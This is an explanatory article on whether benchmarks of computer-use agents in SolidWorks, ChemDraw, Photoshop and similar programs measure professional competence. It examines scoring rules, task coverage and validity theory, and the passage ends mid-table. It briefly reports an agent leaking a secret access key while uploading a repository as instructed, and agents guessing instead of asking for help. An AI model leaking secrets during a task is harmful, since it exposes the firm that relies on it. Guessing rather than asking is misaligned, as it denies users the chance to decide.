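# Do expert-software benchmarks measure professional competence? Validity of GUI tasks in engineering, chemistry and digital design

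## Professional software, computer-use agents and what it means to measure competence

Expert software means programs that serve one trade or science. SolidWorks, ChemDraw and Photoshop are well-known examples. Mechanical engineers use SolidWorks, a computer-aided design (CAD) program, to sketch a flat outline, give it dimensions, pull it into a solid, cut holes and round edges. They then fit the parts together into an assembly and produce the drawings a workshop uses to make them. Chemists use ChemDraw to draw molecules and reaction schemes for papers, patents and laboratory notebooks. Digital designers and retouchers use Photoshop to correct and combine photographs for advertisements, packaging and web pages.

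In all three programs, the file holds more than the picture on the screen, so a result can look right and still be of little use to the next person who opens it. A SolidWorks part keeps the sequence of operations that built it, so a colleague can change a wall from 3 to 4 millimetres and the rest of the part updates to match. ChemDraw treats a line between two atoms as a chemical bond, and can calculate a formula and molecular weight from the drawing. A Photoshop document keeps its layers separate, so someone can later remove the headline without repainting the sky behind it.

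AI developers are building computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate a computer to carry out an instruction. Researchers have begun to test these agents on expert software, using tasks written or contributed by people who know the programs. Each test produces a percentage score, but a high score does not by itself show that an agent could do an engineer's or a chemist's work. Judging that requires some theory that psychologists worked out decades ago for testing people.

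### The agent and the task

A computer-use agent consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model. The harness takes a screenshot and passes it to the model along with the instruction. The model outputs an action, such as clicking at a position, typing text or pressing keys. The harness carries out the action, waits a moment and takes a new screenshot. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or runs out of steps. Many harnesses also let the model type commands or run scripts, which can replace many clicks.

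A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The best known for computer use is OSWorld, which XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, reviewed each of OSWorld's 361 tasks. In a typical one, the instruction is to fill the background layer of an image with green and leave the object layer alone. In the starting state, the image is already open in GIMP, a free image editor, and the environment is a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) running Ubuntu Linux. When the agent stops, the checker, here a script, compares the state of the machine with a target state. The score is the share of tasks that pass.

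The checker scores only the final result. An agent that succeeds through an odd series of actions gets the same credit as one that works the way a person would, and an agent that fails at the last click gets zero, just like one that never found the right menu. Dong (2026) objects in *OSWorld-Pro* that such scoring hides why agents fail. OSWorld-Pro therefore divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and scores each subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

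### From two-minute tasks to two-hour ones

The median OSWorld task takes six actions and took human testers about two minutes. Early agents passed fewer than 10% of the tasks, while the students who served as the human baseline passed 72%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed 86.0% and the top system 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Epoch AI concluded that a near-perfect score means an agent can do simple, realistic jobs in popular free applications, such as adding page numbers to a document. It also found that nearly half the tasks need little or no clicking. About a tenth contain serious errors, it found, so if that share still holds, 90% is close to the highest achievable score.

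OSWorld no longer distinguishes well between strong agents, and it never included tasks in SolidWorks, ChemDraw or Photoshop. Benchmark builders have made their tests harder in two ways, by using more specialised programs and by setting longer tasks. Expert-software benchmarks take the first approach. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, mostly takes the second, though a few of its tasks use specialist programs such as FreeCAD, for computer-aided design, and MuseScore, for musical notation.

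*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as in the first version. In one, the agent has to file an expenses claim by reading the company's guideline, finding the right amounts among receipts, emails and bank records, and recovering an employee's details from an old report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence conflicts, the agent should ask the user, who is played by a second model. The designers rebuilt 31 websites, from email to banking, to control and score what happens on them.

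Each workflow has about 27 checkpoints, which yield two scores. The full pass rate, which the benchmark calls binary completion, is the share of tasks on which an agent satisfies every checkpoint. The partial score, as Epoch AI defines it, is the average fraction of checkpoints satisfied per task. The best agent at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, had a full pass rate of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. The same model had scored 83.5% on the older benchmark.

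By the end of August, much higher scores had appeared. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, reported a 73% "success rate" for Simular's agent Sai. But Steel.dev's leaderboard, which collects published results and notes the conditions of each, lists that 73% as a partial score. Sai's full pass rate was 28.25%, about eight percentage points above the launch figure of 20.6%, which used the same metric.

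| Agent | Partial score | Full pass rate | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June 2026) | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's authors |
| Sai (August 2026) | 73.0% | 28.25% | Simular |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta, in its own harness |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 72.6% | none listed | OpenAI, on the tasks that work offline |
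| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

Claude Fable 5.1, introduced in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on 1 September, has the highest full pass rate in these results, at 41.7%, but its score is not directly comparable with the others. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a rival model, notes in a footnote that Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading for that run, and Steel.dev gives the same warning. The next highest rate is Muse Spark's 32.0%. Even without Claude's score, the results are only roughly comparable, because the benchmark's August release changed some tasks and some of the grading.

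The tasks that Sai finished contribute 28.25 points to its partial score of 73. The other 44.75 points come from the 71.75% of tasks that it did not finish, on which it earned about 62% of the available credit. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.8 gives 43%. Much of the summer's progress therefore came from agents getting further into tasks that they still did not finish. Completion rate and partial score can also rank agents differently. Muse Spark finished more tasks than Sai but had a lower partial score, although the difference of about four finished tasks out of 108 is too small to mean much.

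### What testers mean by validity

The ability a tester wants to measure is called the construct. Here the construct is competence in a profession's work, which nobody can observe directly. A tester sees an agent (or a job applicant) do particular tasks on a particular day and infers competence from them.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out the main ways to support that inference. Content validity requires showing that the tasks are a fair sample of the work they represent. Criterion validity requires showing that scores correlate with an outside measure of performance, such as supervisors' ratings or the number of drawings a workshop sends back. Cronbach and Meehl were most interested in cases where neither is enough, because no agreed list of the work exists and no outside measure fully captures the ability. Professional competence seems to be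 such a case. The tester then needs a theory of the ability and has to check whether scores behave as the theory predicts.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies these distinctions to AI agents. One of its examples of weak content validity is a benchmark for "agentic tool use" that covers only the kinds of tool use that are easy to score automatically. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that about 90% of its benchmark's tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned each field from YouTube tutorials, official documentation and their own experiments with the software. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to do at scale. Relying on annotators from outside a field also raises a question about content validity. A careful outsider may well write a realistic expenses claim, but it is less clear that they would know which parts of a CAD job give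 an engineer trouble.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, shifted attention from the test to the conclusions people draw from it. In his chapter *Validity* (1989), he argued that evidence supports a particular use of a test's scores to some degree, but never makes the test itself valid. He named two threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the tasks leave out part of the ability. For example, a CAD test that supplies every dimension doesn't measure the ability to choose dimensions. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the ability, as when an agent knows which feature a part needs but misses a tiny icon.

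Which variance counts as irrelevant depends on the construct being measured. One OSWorld task asks the agent to align a textbox on a slide, and the two reviewers at Epoch AI could not agree whether this meant moving the text inside the box or the box across the slide. They regard guessing the intention as a separate skill from using a computer, so the ambiguity is noise in a test of computer use. But they also noticed that the more familiar a reviewer was with the conventions for slides, images or code, the less often an instruction seemed hopelessly ambiguous. Knowing what people in a trade normally mean by a vague request is part of knowing the trade, so some of that variance would be relevant in a test of professional competence.

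### Four inferences in one sentence

Michael Kane, also a specialist in educational testing, turned these ideas into a procedure, set out most fully in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The evaluator lists every inference between observing a performance and acting on the result, then looks for evidence for each, starting with the weakest. There are usually four inferences: from the observed performance to a score, from the score to all similar tasks, from those tasks to the job, and from the job to a decision. For example, an invented result, "the agent passes 30% of CAD tasks", might rest on 100 parts that an agent modelled in SolidWorks.

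Scoring the 100 files as "30%" assumes that the checker passes good parts and fails bad ones. A checker that compares only volumes would pass a bracket with its holes in the wrong places. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes a similar case, in which the task calls for the shortest walking route but the checker checks only the waypoints, so a driving route would earn credit. In a much worse case, from a study Caban cites, agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks. Readers also need to know what the percentage counts, since Sai's 28% and its 73% describe the same performance.

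The phrase "CAD tasks" then extends the result from these 100 parts to all similar tasks. If the 100 were a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 9 percentage points, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 21% and 39%. With 20 tasks, the margin would be 20 points. But nobody samples CAD tasks at random, because no list of all CAD tasks exists, and the formula does not cover error from an unrepresentative selection. Task length alone can change the pass rate a great deal, and the same agent will score higher on a benchmark that favors short tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

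Inferring competence at an engineer's job from performance on CAD tasks is the largest step. It assumes that whatever the tasks leave out is either unimportant or correlated with what they include. An engineer also finds out what the customer needs, notices that two requirements conflict, and changes the part when the supplier changes the motor. Agents seem to be weak at this kind of work. The failures that *OSWORLD 2.0* analyses come mostly from dropped constraints, missed messages, guessing instead of asking and skipped checks, and much less from trouble with the controls. A CAD task that states everything at the start and never changes gives an agent few chances to fail in those ways, so its pass rate could overstate the agent's competence. It might also understate it, if colleagues at work would catch mistakes that a checker scores as zero. Only an outside measure of performance at work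 can show how far the pass rate differs from professional competence.

Whether an agent with a 30% pass rate is worth using depends heavily on how long it takes to tell the good parts from the bad. Suppose an engineer needs time *T* to model a part and time *c* to check the agent's attempt. If the agent goes first and the engineer redoes the failures, the engineer spends an average of *c* + 0.7*T* per part, which is less than *T* only when checking takes less than 30% of the modelling time. This calculation leaves out the bad parts that pass the check and the price of running the agent, which is not always small. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task on OSWorld 2.0, or about $350 for each task it finished.

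Cross took this last step with Sai's 73% and concluded that roughly three-quarters of the tasks could run without human intervention. The full pass rate puts that share at a little over a quarter, so a firm that planned its staffing on the article would provide people for about a quarter of the tasks when nearly three-quarters would need them.

An agent can also pass a task while causing harm. The safety checks in *OSWORLD 2.0* found a case in which an agent can upload a code repository as instructed and thereby leak a secret access key from one of the files. A firm would want to know about that risk before giving the agent access to its drawings.

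## From an expert's task to a success rate: ProSoftArena step by step

*ProSoftArena* (Ai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 13 professional programs and sorts the tasks into levels. It is a good case to examine in detail because it includes SolidWorks, ChemDraw and Photoshop in one benchmark. The other ten programs are AutoCAD (technical drawings), ANSYS (simulations of stress and heat), Multisim (electronic circuits), Illustrator (vector graphics), ImageJ (microscope and medical images), ArcGIS (maps), NVivo (interview transcripts and similar texts), the statistics language R, Excel and the code editor VSCode.

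Researchers at Wuhan University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and several other institutions posted *ProSoftArena* as a preprint around New Year 2026 and presented a revised version that June at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. The preprint calls its 436 tasks a "rigorous measure of true capability in professional software environments". Whether that is right depends mostly on what the tasks are.

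### From a brightness slider to a months-long project

An L1 task uses a single function of a single program, such as changing an image's brightness in Photoshop. L2 tasks combine several operations in one program to produce a finished result, such as a drawing of a standard outdoor badminton court in AutoCAD. L3 tasks require the agent to move work between programs, for instance by adding up residents street by street in ArcGIS and then calculating percentages in Excel. L4 tasks are open-ended, like designing a cartoon logo with a sun and a smile for a children's dental clinic.

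L5 covers real projects that run for weeks or months, involve several departments, and have requirements that change along the way. An agent that could manage such a project would come close to doing the job, as most people understand it. ProSoftArena has no L5 tasks and explicitly leaves this level to future work.

| Level | What the agent has to do | Tasks | Average time for an expert | Shortest and longest |
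|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Use one function | 252 | 14.8 s | 3 s to 65 s |
| L2 | Finish a task in one program | 164 | 83.1 s | 5 s to 10 min |
| L3 | Carry work across programs | 10 | 506.8 s | 350 s to 647 s |
| L4 | Create something from an open brief | 10 | none given | none given |
| L5 | Deliver a project | 0 | | |

Multiplying each average by the number of tasks gives about 6.2 hours. In other words, one expert could get through all 426 timed tasks in a working day, and the L1 tasks, which are more than half of the benchmark, would take up only the first hour. The whole set is about as much work as four typical tasks from OSWorld 2.0. (The conference version has 456 tasks. If its extra L3 tasks are as long as the first ten, the total rises to about 7.6 hours.)

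The preprint also argues, based on human performance, that its tasks take longer than those in existing benchmarks. That is true of L3, but no L1 task took longer than 65 seconds, so the median for the whole benchmark can't be longer than that either. The median for the original OSWorld is about two minutes. Some of this difference probably comes from the people timed, because OSWorld used students and ProSoftArena used experts demonstrating tasks in programs they knew well. ProSoftArena does look harder by number of steps, with an average of 12.9 against a median of six for OSWorld.

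### How a triangle becomes a 1 or a 0

Twelve experts, chosen for their command of the programs, wrote the tasks. Most of them must have covered more than one program, since there were 13 programs, 20 subfields and at least two reviewers per task. The experts took L1 tasks from official software manuals and based L2 tasks on routine professional work and public tutorials, some of them from YouTube. They designed the L3 tasks together and based the L4 briefs on existing human creative work.

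The supplement to *ProSoftArena* prints one L1 task in full, in which the agent has to draw a triangle in Illustrator. An expert found the operation in Adobe's user guide, wrote the instruction, recorded a three-step, ten-second demonstration and rated the task easy. At least two experts then checked that the task was feasible, that the instruction was clear and that a script could score the result. They threw out tasks that were ambiguous or that no script could score reliably.

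Each run starts from a saved copy of a Windows 11 virtual machine, so nothing remains from earlier attempts. A script downloads an empty drawing, opens it in Illustrator, waits 35 seconds for the program to load, selects the ordinary pointer tool and fits the page to the window. Other tasks start partway through, as work often does, with a half-finished design or a loaded dataset on the screen.

The agent then repeats the usual cycle of looking at the screen and acting. Most of the tested models could receive the screen in three forms: a plain screenshot, a screenshot with a text list of the buttons and fields on it (the accessibility tree, which screen readers also use), or a screenshot with a numbered label on each clickable element. The agent can move the mouse, click, type, scroll, copy, paste, wait, give up or declare the task done. For the triangle, GPT-4o correctly decided to pick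 the polygon tool, but it chose the wrong labels and selected neighbouring tools such as the ellipse and the rectangle.

When the agent stops, a second script saves the drawing and copies it out of the virtual machine. The checker searches the file for a polygon with three corners and returns 1 if it finds one and 0 if it doesn't. It ignores the triangle's size, color and position, which is reasonable because the instruction doesn't mention them. Each automatically scored task has its own checker. Checkers for Photoshop edits compare the picture's pixels with those of a reference image, and checkers for VSCode can read the settings file. Before using a checker, the researchers had an expert complete the task and confirmed that the script gave the right score.

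ProSoftArena also limits the number of steps, and the limit is tight for the longest tasks. The general-purpose models had 35 steps at L1, 55 at L2 and L4, and 100 at L3. An expert needed all 55 steps to model a syringe's barrel, plunger and needle in SolidWorks, which is an L2 task. Another L2 task took an expert 82 steps, and one L3 task took 109. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because a model can combine a mouse movement, a click and some typing in a single step. Still, an agent capable of modelling the syringe could run out of steps after a few mistakes.

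### The scores, and a correction

Claude Sonnet 4, running as a computer-use agent with direct control of the machine, had the best overall results in the preprint. It passed 45.9% of L1 tasks, a reported 24.4% of L2 tasks and none of the ten L3 tasks. GPT-5, in runs with the accessibility tree, came close at L1 but fell well behind at L2.

| Field | Claude Sonnet 4, L1 | Claude Sonnet 4, L2 | GPT-5, L1 | GPT-5, L2 |
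|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art and design | 34.6% | 10.7% | 43.6% | 7.1% |
| Business | 74.4% | 53.2% | 77.5% | 43.5% |
| Natural science | 47.1% | 19.2% | 48.1% | 4.0% |
| Health and medicine | 33.3% | 10.7% | 28.2% | 10.7% |
| Social science | 43.8% | 9.1% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Technology and engineering | 41.7% | 17.5% | 42.9% | 12.2% |
| All fields, as the preprint gives them | 45.9% | 24.4% | 45.1% | 13.5% |

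Agents score unusually high in business, but this may have little to do with their grasp of the subject. The researchers attribute the scores to R, the field's main program, which has a simple interface and accepts scripts, so a model can write code instead of searching for buttons. The names of the other fields also need care. "Technology and engineering" includes programming tasks in VSCode as well as work in SolidWorks, AutoCAD, ANSYS and Multisim. Chemistry has no row of its own. Its tasks are split between natural science and medicine, where they are grouped with tasks involving maps, microscope images and statistics.

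Scores varied considerably with how a model received the screen. GPT-5 passed 8.6% of L2 tasks with plain screenshots, 13.5% with the accessibility tree and 19.1% with numbered labels. At L1, the tree worked better than the labels. The tasks, programs and model stayed the same, so this variation does not reflect what GPT-5 knew about the work.

The researchers also examined 150 failed runs and found bad plans, gaps in knowledge of the field or the program, and clicks in the wrong place, though they don't say how common each was. In one run, GPT-5 had to insert a blank row in a spreadsheet and then delete a column. It inserted the row but didn't register that it had, and kept inserting rows until it ran out of steps.

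L4 has no success rate. The researchers compared the agents' logos with logos by human designers and found many of the agents' attempts incomplete or even shapeless. They attribute this to the fine mouse control that drawing requires and the difficulty of turning a word like "warm" into a series of operations.

Ai and colleagues report a best L2 result of 20.6% in the conference version and 24.4% in the preprint. The preprint's own rates for individual fields already pointed to the lower number. When a field has few tasks, we can infer the number of tasks from the percentages, since 3.6% is one pass in 28 and 3.7% is one in 27. This gives 28 L2 tasks for art, 27 for business, 26 for natural science, 28 for medicine, 11 for social science and 42 for engineering, or 162 of the 164. Weighting GPT-5's rates by these counts reproduces its overall scores of 8.6% and 19.1% exactly. The same calculation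 for Claude gives about 21%, so the 24.4% was most likely a slip, and 20.6% is the figure to use. The conference's poster page for *ProSoftArena* still gives the older number, along with a third task count of 437.

The small groups also make differences between fields unreliable. Claude's 9.1% in social science, for example, is one task out of 11.

According to the summary in Papernotes' *ProSoftArena*, the conference version doubled L3 and L4 to 20 tasks each and added two agents. One of them, Agent-S, had the best L1 score at 48.6%, against 45.1% for Claude. Claude stayed ahead at L2, and every agent still scored zero at L3.

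All the models in these results date from 2025 or earlier, which makes them old by December 2026, and nobody seems to have published a run with a newer one. In February 2026 the project page of Ai and colleagues still listed the data and code as coming "soon" and had no leaderboard. Agents have since improved a great deal at general computer use. In *ROSWORLD* (2026), which compares ordinary computer control with control through a robot's hands, five models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each attempted 40 OSWorld tasks with ordinary control and together passed 185 of the 200 attempts. Current agents would almost certainly do much better on ProSoftArena than Claude Sonnet 4 did, especially at L1, but how much better they would do in SolidWorks or NVivo is unclear.

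### What happened when a person could help

ProSoftArena also tested two ways for an agent to work with a person. In the first, an expert watches the agent, takes over when it goes wrong, and then hands back control. In the second, the agent has an extra action for requesting help, and the expert does only what it asks. Both were tested only on VSCode tasks, with GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba.

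| Model and level | Alone | Expert can take over | Agent can ask | Expert's time at the controls, per task, when taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, L1 | 55.6% | 100% | 55.6% | 16.0 s |
| GPT-5, L2 | 26.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% | 47.5 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, L1 | 38.9% | 100% | 38.9% | 20.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, L2 | 6.7% | 66.7% | 13.3% | 62.4 s |

The preprint concludes that modest human oversight can greatly improve reliability. Success rates do rise steeply, and with the expert's help Qwen2.5-VL needed 12.5 steps per L2 task, down from 44.6 alone. But the correction times in the last column cast doubt on the conclusion. Across the benchmark, an expert takes 14.8 seconds on average to complete an L1 task, and in these trials the expert spent longer than that on corrections alone. At L2 the corrections took 47.5 and 62.4 seconds, compared with an average of 83.1 seconds for the whole task. VSCode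 tasks may take longer than average, so the true time saving could be larger than it seems.

But those seconds don't include the time the expert spent watching. In a separate experiment in Illustrator, Qwen2.5-VL took 19 to 29 minutes at L1 (apparently per task), depending on how it received the screen contents, which is longer than most people would wait to avoid ten seconds of work.

Letting the agents ask for help made little difference, because they hardly ever asked. Neither model asked at L1, and at L2 they averaged 0.3 and 0.2 requests per task. GPT-5 improved from 26.7% to 33.3% at L2, which is one extra task if there were 15 L2 tasks, a number that fits the percentages. Guessing instead of asking was also among the main failures of much newer models on OSWorld 2.0. This may be the more important of the two results for someone considering using an agent, because they wouldn't have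 to watch an agent that asked for help when it needed it.

### How rigorous a measure?

ProSoftArena claims to rigorously measure capability "in professional software environments", which is narrower than competence in a profession. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between fluency with an interface, shown by finding the right control, and professional use, which also requires keeping the purpose of the work in mind while the file changes over many actions. By that standard, L1 tests little beyond fluency. One L1 task in the business field is to add two filter buttons to a spreadsheet "to enable regional sales analysis", but the sheet has only two columns and three rows, so there is little to analyze.

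L2 has a better claim to measure professional competence. Someone who draws a standard badminton court has to know its dimensions or look them up, and the syringe takes ten minutes of modelling. Models also did better in ChemDraw when the researchers supplied them with facts about the molecules, so those tasks must depend partly on knowledge of the field. But L2 also contains tasks that take five seconds, and the experts rated 48 of the 164 as simple. The 164 tasks cover 20 subfields, or about eight tasks each. *MatToolBench* (2026), a benchmark for materials science, acknowledges ProSoftArena's broad range of software but objects that it doesn't target materials-science workflows or judge results by the field's own criteria. ProSoftArena does include materials science as one of its 20 subfields, with ANSYS as the program.

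L3 should come closest to a day's work, and according to the preprint, it demands deep domain knowledge and long-range planning, but the sample task doesn't show this. Its instructions specify which ArcGIS tool to open and where to find it in the menus, what to enter in each setting, which columns to delete in Excel and which formula to type into which cell. They also forbid changing any setting they don't mention. A geographer would contribute by deciding that the two sets of map data need joining by location, and how to join them, but the instructions already settle both. The agent only has to carry out a long series of steps carefully, for three streets. The researchers chose to print this task, though others may leave more to the agent.

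The 0% at L3 is also hard to interpret, partly because L3 has only ten tasks. The sample task awards half a point for each of its two phases, so the score could mean either that no agent completed a single phase or that only full passes counted.

The benchmark gets several important things right. Agents work in the programs professionals use, including expensive commercial ones that many benchmarks replace with free substitutes. It reports each level separately, so many easy L1 passes cannot hide a failure at L2. It also defines L5 but includes no tasks at that level, which makes the largest gap in its coverage easy to see.

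The measure was good enough to support a negative conclusion about the agents of 2025. An agent that fails more than half of a set of tasks that each take an expert 15 seconds cannot replace that expert at the mouse and keyboard. A high score would show much less, since an agent could pass every L1 and L2 task without having to decide what needed doing. Even the negative conclusion applies only to work done with the mouse and keyboard. In *ComAct*, a later paper with the same first author, Ai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 a new set of CAD tasks, and it passed none by clicking but some by writing scripts.

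## Which occupations and which programs get tested

A benchmark's tasks can be a fair sample of professional work only if they cover the right occupations and programs. OSWorld uses popular applications that anyone can install for free. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 engineering programs that domain experts picked. Other researchers start from an official register of occupations, or rank programs by how much economic activity depends on them. The programs must also run repeatedly on a virtual machine with nobody there to log in, which rules out many of the programs that firms use.

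Benchmarks that select occupations from a register usually use O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Each of its 1,016 entries describes an occupation's typical tasks, its more general work activities and the technology it uses. One of the tasks for accountants, for example, is preparing adjusting journal entries. O*NET's occupation codes are compatible with those in US employment and wage statistics, so researchers can work out how many people do a kind of work and what they earn.

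### Forty-three benchmarks on one map

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used O*NET to compare what benchmarks test with what people do for a living. They collected 43 benchmarks in which an agent acts step by step and at least some tasks resemble work. These contain 72,342 tasks, of which they analysed a sample of 10,288 to save money. They drew tasks from each large benchmark in batches of five until new batches added few new categories.

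GPT-5 read each sampled task and picked every category that fitted from two trees. One tree divides work by field, into 23 job families and then into occupations and their tasks. The other divides it by activity, such as getting information or working with computers, and has 41 categories at its finest level. Wang and colleagues then calculated coverage:

*c*(*E*, *T*) = |*φ*(*E*)| / |*P*(*T*)|

Here *E* is a set of benchmark tasks, *φ*(*E*) is the set of categories that GPT-5 assigned to them, and *P*(*T*) is the set of all categories in tree *T*. Together, the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the fields and 85.4% of the activities.

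The formula counts a category as fully covered once it contains one task, and the categories behind the field percentages are large. OSWorld's 30.4% is 7/23 and the overall 56.5% is 13/23, so the categories must be whole job families. A single bookkeeping task would be enough to cover "Business and Financial Operations", which includes accountants, budget analysts and other occupations. Wang and colleagues also note that a task can be relevant to a field without representing the scope, context and difficulty of the work. They found that 27% of tasks involve only one activity, while real jobs mix many.

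Most benchmark examples are in computing and mathematics, an occupational family with 7.6% of US employment. Architecture and engineering gets 0.7% of the examples, although Wang and colleagues estimate that 71% of its work is digital. Management (88% digital) gets 1.4% and legal work (70% digital) gets 0.3%. The researchers suspect that programming dominates because its tasks are easy to state and check.

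The 71% also comes from a language model, which sorted each occupation's tasks into digital and physical. Writing a report counts as digital, so the share of engineering done in CAD or simulation programs must be smaller.

The 0.7% depends on GPT-5's labels, and Wang and colleagues describe two manual checks of them. In the main text, two annotators looked at 90 examples, with agreement of 90.9% for fields and 89.3% for activities. In the appendix, three graduate students looked at 20 examples from each benchmark, and agreement was 92% and 93%. Many disagreements came from vague tasks, such as building a music recommendation system, which could belong to media or computing.

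A labeling error rate of 8% or 9% is acceptable for a large category, but the errors could outnumber the tasks in a tiny one. Suppose 9% of tasks are mislabeled and a tenth of those are engineering tasks. Engineering's share would then be 1.6%, more than double the published figure but still very small.

The choice of benchmarks matters more. The 43 include OSWorld and nine freelance projects from the Remote Labor Index, but no benchmark devoted to CAD, circuit design or engineering simulation. Some already existed, such as FEABench, which has 215 tasks in the simulation program COMSOL. The 0.7% is about 134 of 19,179 examples, a total that probably counts a task once for each field it touches. The neglect that Wang and colleagues found was real, but their figure is already out of date because EngiWorld alone has since added 1,301 tasks, most of them in engineering.

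### Ranking programs by GDP

O*NET describes occupations, but a benchmark builder still has to choose which programs to install. Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, chose programs by estimating how much of US GDP passes through each one. For each of 894 occupations, they multiplied employment by average wage, then scaled the results to add up to total GDP. A language model with web search then listed the types of software each occupation uses and the main products of each type. After some cleaning, the catalogue contained about 16,600 programs in about 1,400 categories.

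Each program's share follows from a chain of multiplications, summed over all occupations:

GDP of program = Σ (GDP of occupation × share of work done on computers × share of that in this type of software × program's share within the type)

To use invented numbers, suppose an occupation accounts for $100 billion, does 60% of its work on computers and 30% of that in CAD, and uses SolidWorks for 40% of its CAD work. It would contribute 100 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 = $7.2 billion to SolidWorks. For the actual ranking, the language model estimated the CAD and SolidWorks shares, and Aggarwal and colleagues warn readers not to cite the ranking.

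Next they removed every program they couldn't run freely in a closed environment. More than half of the catalogue failed on access alone: 4,651 programs need an account from an organisation, 3,279 need a free account, and about 661 need special hardware. Further conditions on price, operating system and interface left about 3,400 programs. When a valuable program failed, they replaced it with the closest alternative that passed. The Bloomberg Terminal, a financial data service to which the method attributes $79.5 billion of GDP, needed a replacement.

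The final list had room for 500 programs, with 100 places for those with the highest GDP overall, 200 for fields such as healthcare, education, engineering and science, 116 spread across all occupation groups, and 84 for niche programs and missing categories. The procedure selected about 488 programs and made about 429 substitutions. If each substitution filled one place, nearly nine in ten of the selected programs are substitutes.

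Aggarwal and colleagues had enough computing budget to build 200. Because of a bug in the selection code, these include 53 that would not otherwise have made the top 200, although all 53 are on the longer list.

The CUA-World benchmark has 12,103 tasks and covers all 22 civilian occupation groups. Its engineering programs include FreeCAD, and its life-science programs include PyMOL, which displays molecules in three dimensions. In the April 2026 results, Gemini 3 Flash did best on the main test set, with a full pass rate of 22.6%. It passed 25.6% of tasks in general software and 19.9% in specialised software. On a harder set with one long task per program, GPT-5.4 passed 27.5% when it had no cost limit. Language models wrote the tasks, and nobody has solved all of them from start to finish, so some failures may be due to flawed tasks.

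Ranking programs by GDP is useful for showing where automation would be worth most, but less helpful for judging competence in a particular profession. Excel, Word, Chrome, Outlook and VSCode top the ranking because so many occupations use them. A program that every synthetic chemist needs could rank far below a calendar because there are few synthetic chemists. Reserving places for science and engineering corrects for this, but the researchers choose how many to reserve.

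### Fifty-five subfields, and three ways to count

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) chose the occupations for *Agents' Last Exam* from the O*NET register after considering an economic ranking. They used a language model to screen all 1,016 entries for work whose main product can be made at a computer, which left 117 occupation codes. They grouped these by kind of work and product into 51 subfields, then added four for newer work missing from the register. The 55 subfields form 13 broader domains, including manufacturing, biomolecular design and animation.

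They then placed 16 earlier benchmarks on this map, again with help from a language model. Together, these benchmarks miss 13 of the 55 subfields. The gap in tests of actual work is probably larger, because the 16 include multiple-choice exams such as MMLU, which covers 26 subfields but doesn't involve using any software. OSWorld, which does test software use, covers five.

Three research teams have measured the coverage of some of the same benchmarks and got quite different results. The table also includes WebArena, which tests agents on websites, and GDPval, in which industry experts set and grade professional assignments.

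| Benchmark | Wang and colleagues | Aggarwal and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 7 of 23 (30%) | 3 of 22 (14%) | 5 of 55 (9%) |
| WebArena | 9 of 23 (39%) | 5 of 22 (23%) | 4 of 55 (7%) |
| GDPval | 11 of 23 (48%) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 55 (29%) |

The first two columns use nearly the same occupation groups (Aggarwal and colleagues leave out the military), so OSWorld's drop from seven to three is mainly due to their different counting rules. Wang and colleagues count a group if GPT-5 classifies at least one task as relevant to it. Aggarwal and colleagues count it only if the tasks directly simulate work in one of its occupations. GDPval ranks first in every column, but WebArena and OSWorld swap ranks. A benchmark's reported share of occupations covered therefore means little without the counting rule.

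Agents' Last Exam covers all 55 of its own subfields, and CUA-World covers all 22 groups, both by design. One of the test sets in Agents' Last Exam has 55 tasks, exactly one for each subfield. That is a good way to spread a small number of tasks, but an agent's result on the single manufacturing task is very little evidence of its competence in manufacturing.

### FreeCAD for SolidWorks, GIMP for Photoshop

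Sun and colleagues require tasks to use the software that experts would actually use. They say an architect, for example, would turn a flat blueprint into a 3D model in SolidWorks or Rhino, not AutoCAD. SolidWorks is mainly a mechanical engineering program, so architects might dispute even this example. Most benchmark builders have been less strict. OSWORLD 2.0 uses free programs for all the kinds of work in the table below, while ProSoftArena uses commercial programs and EngiWorld uses both.

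| Work | ProSoftArena | EngiWorld | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
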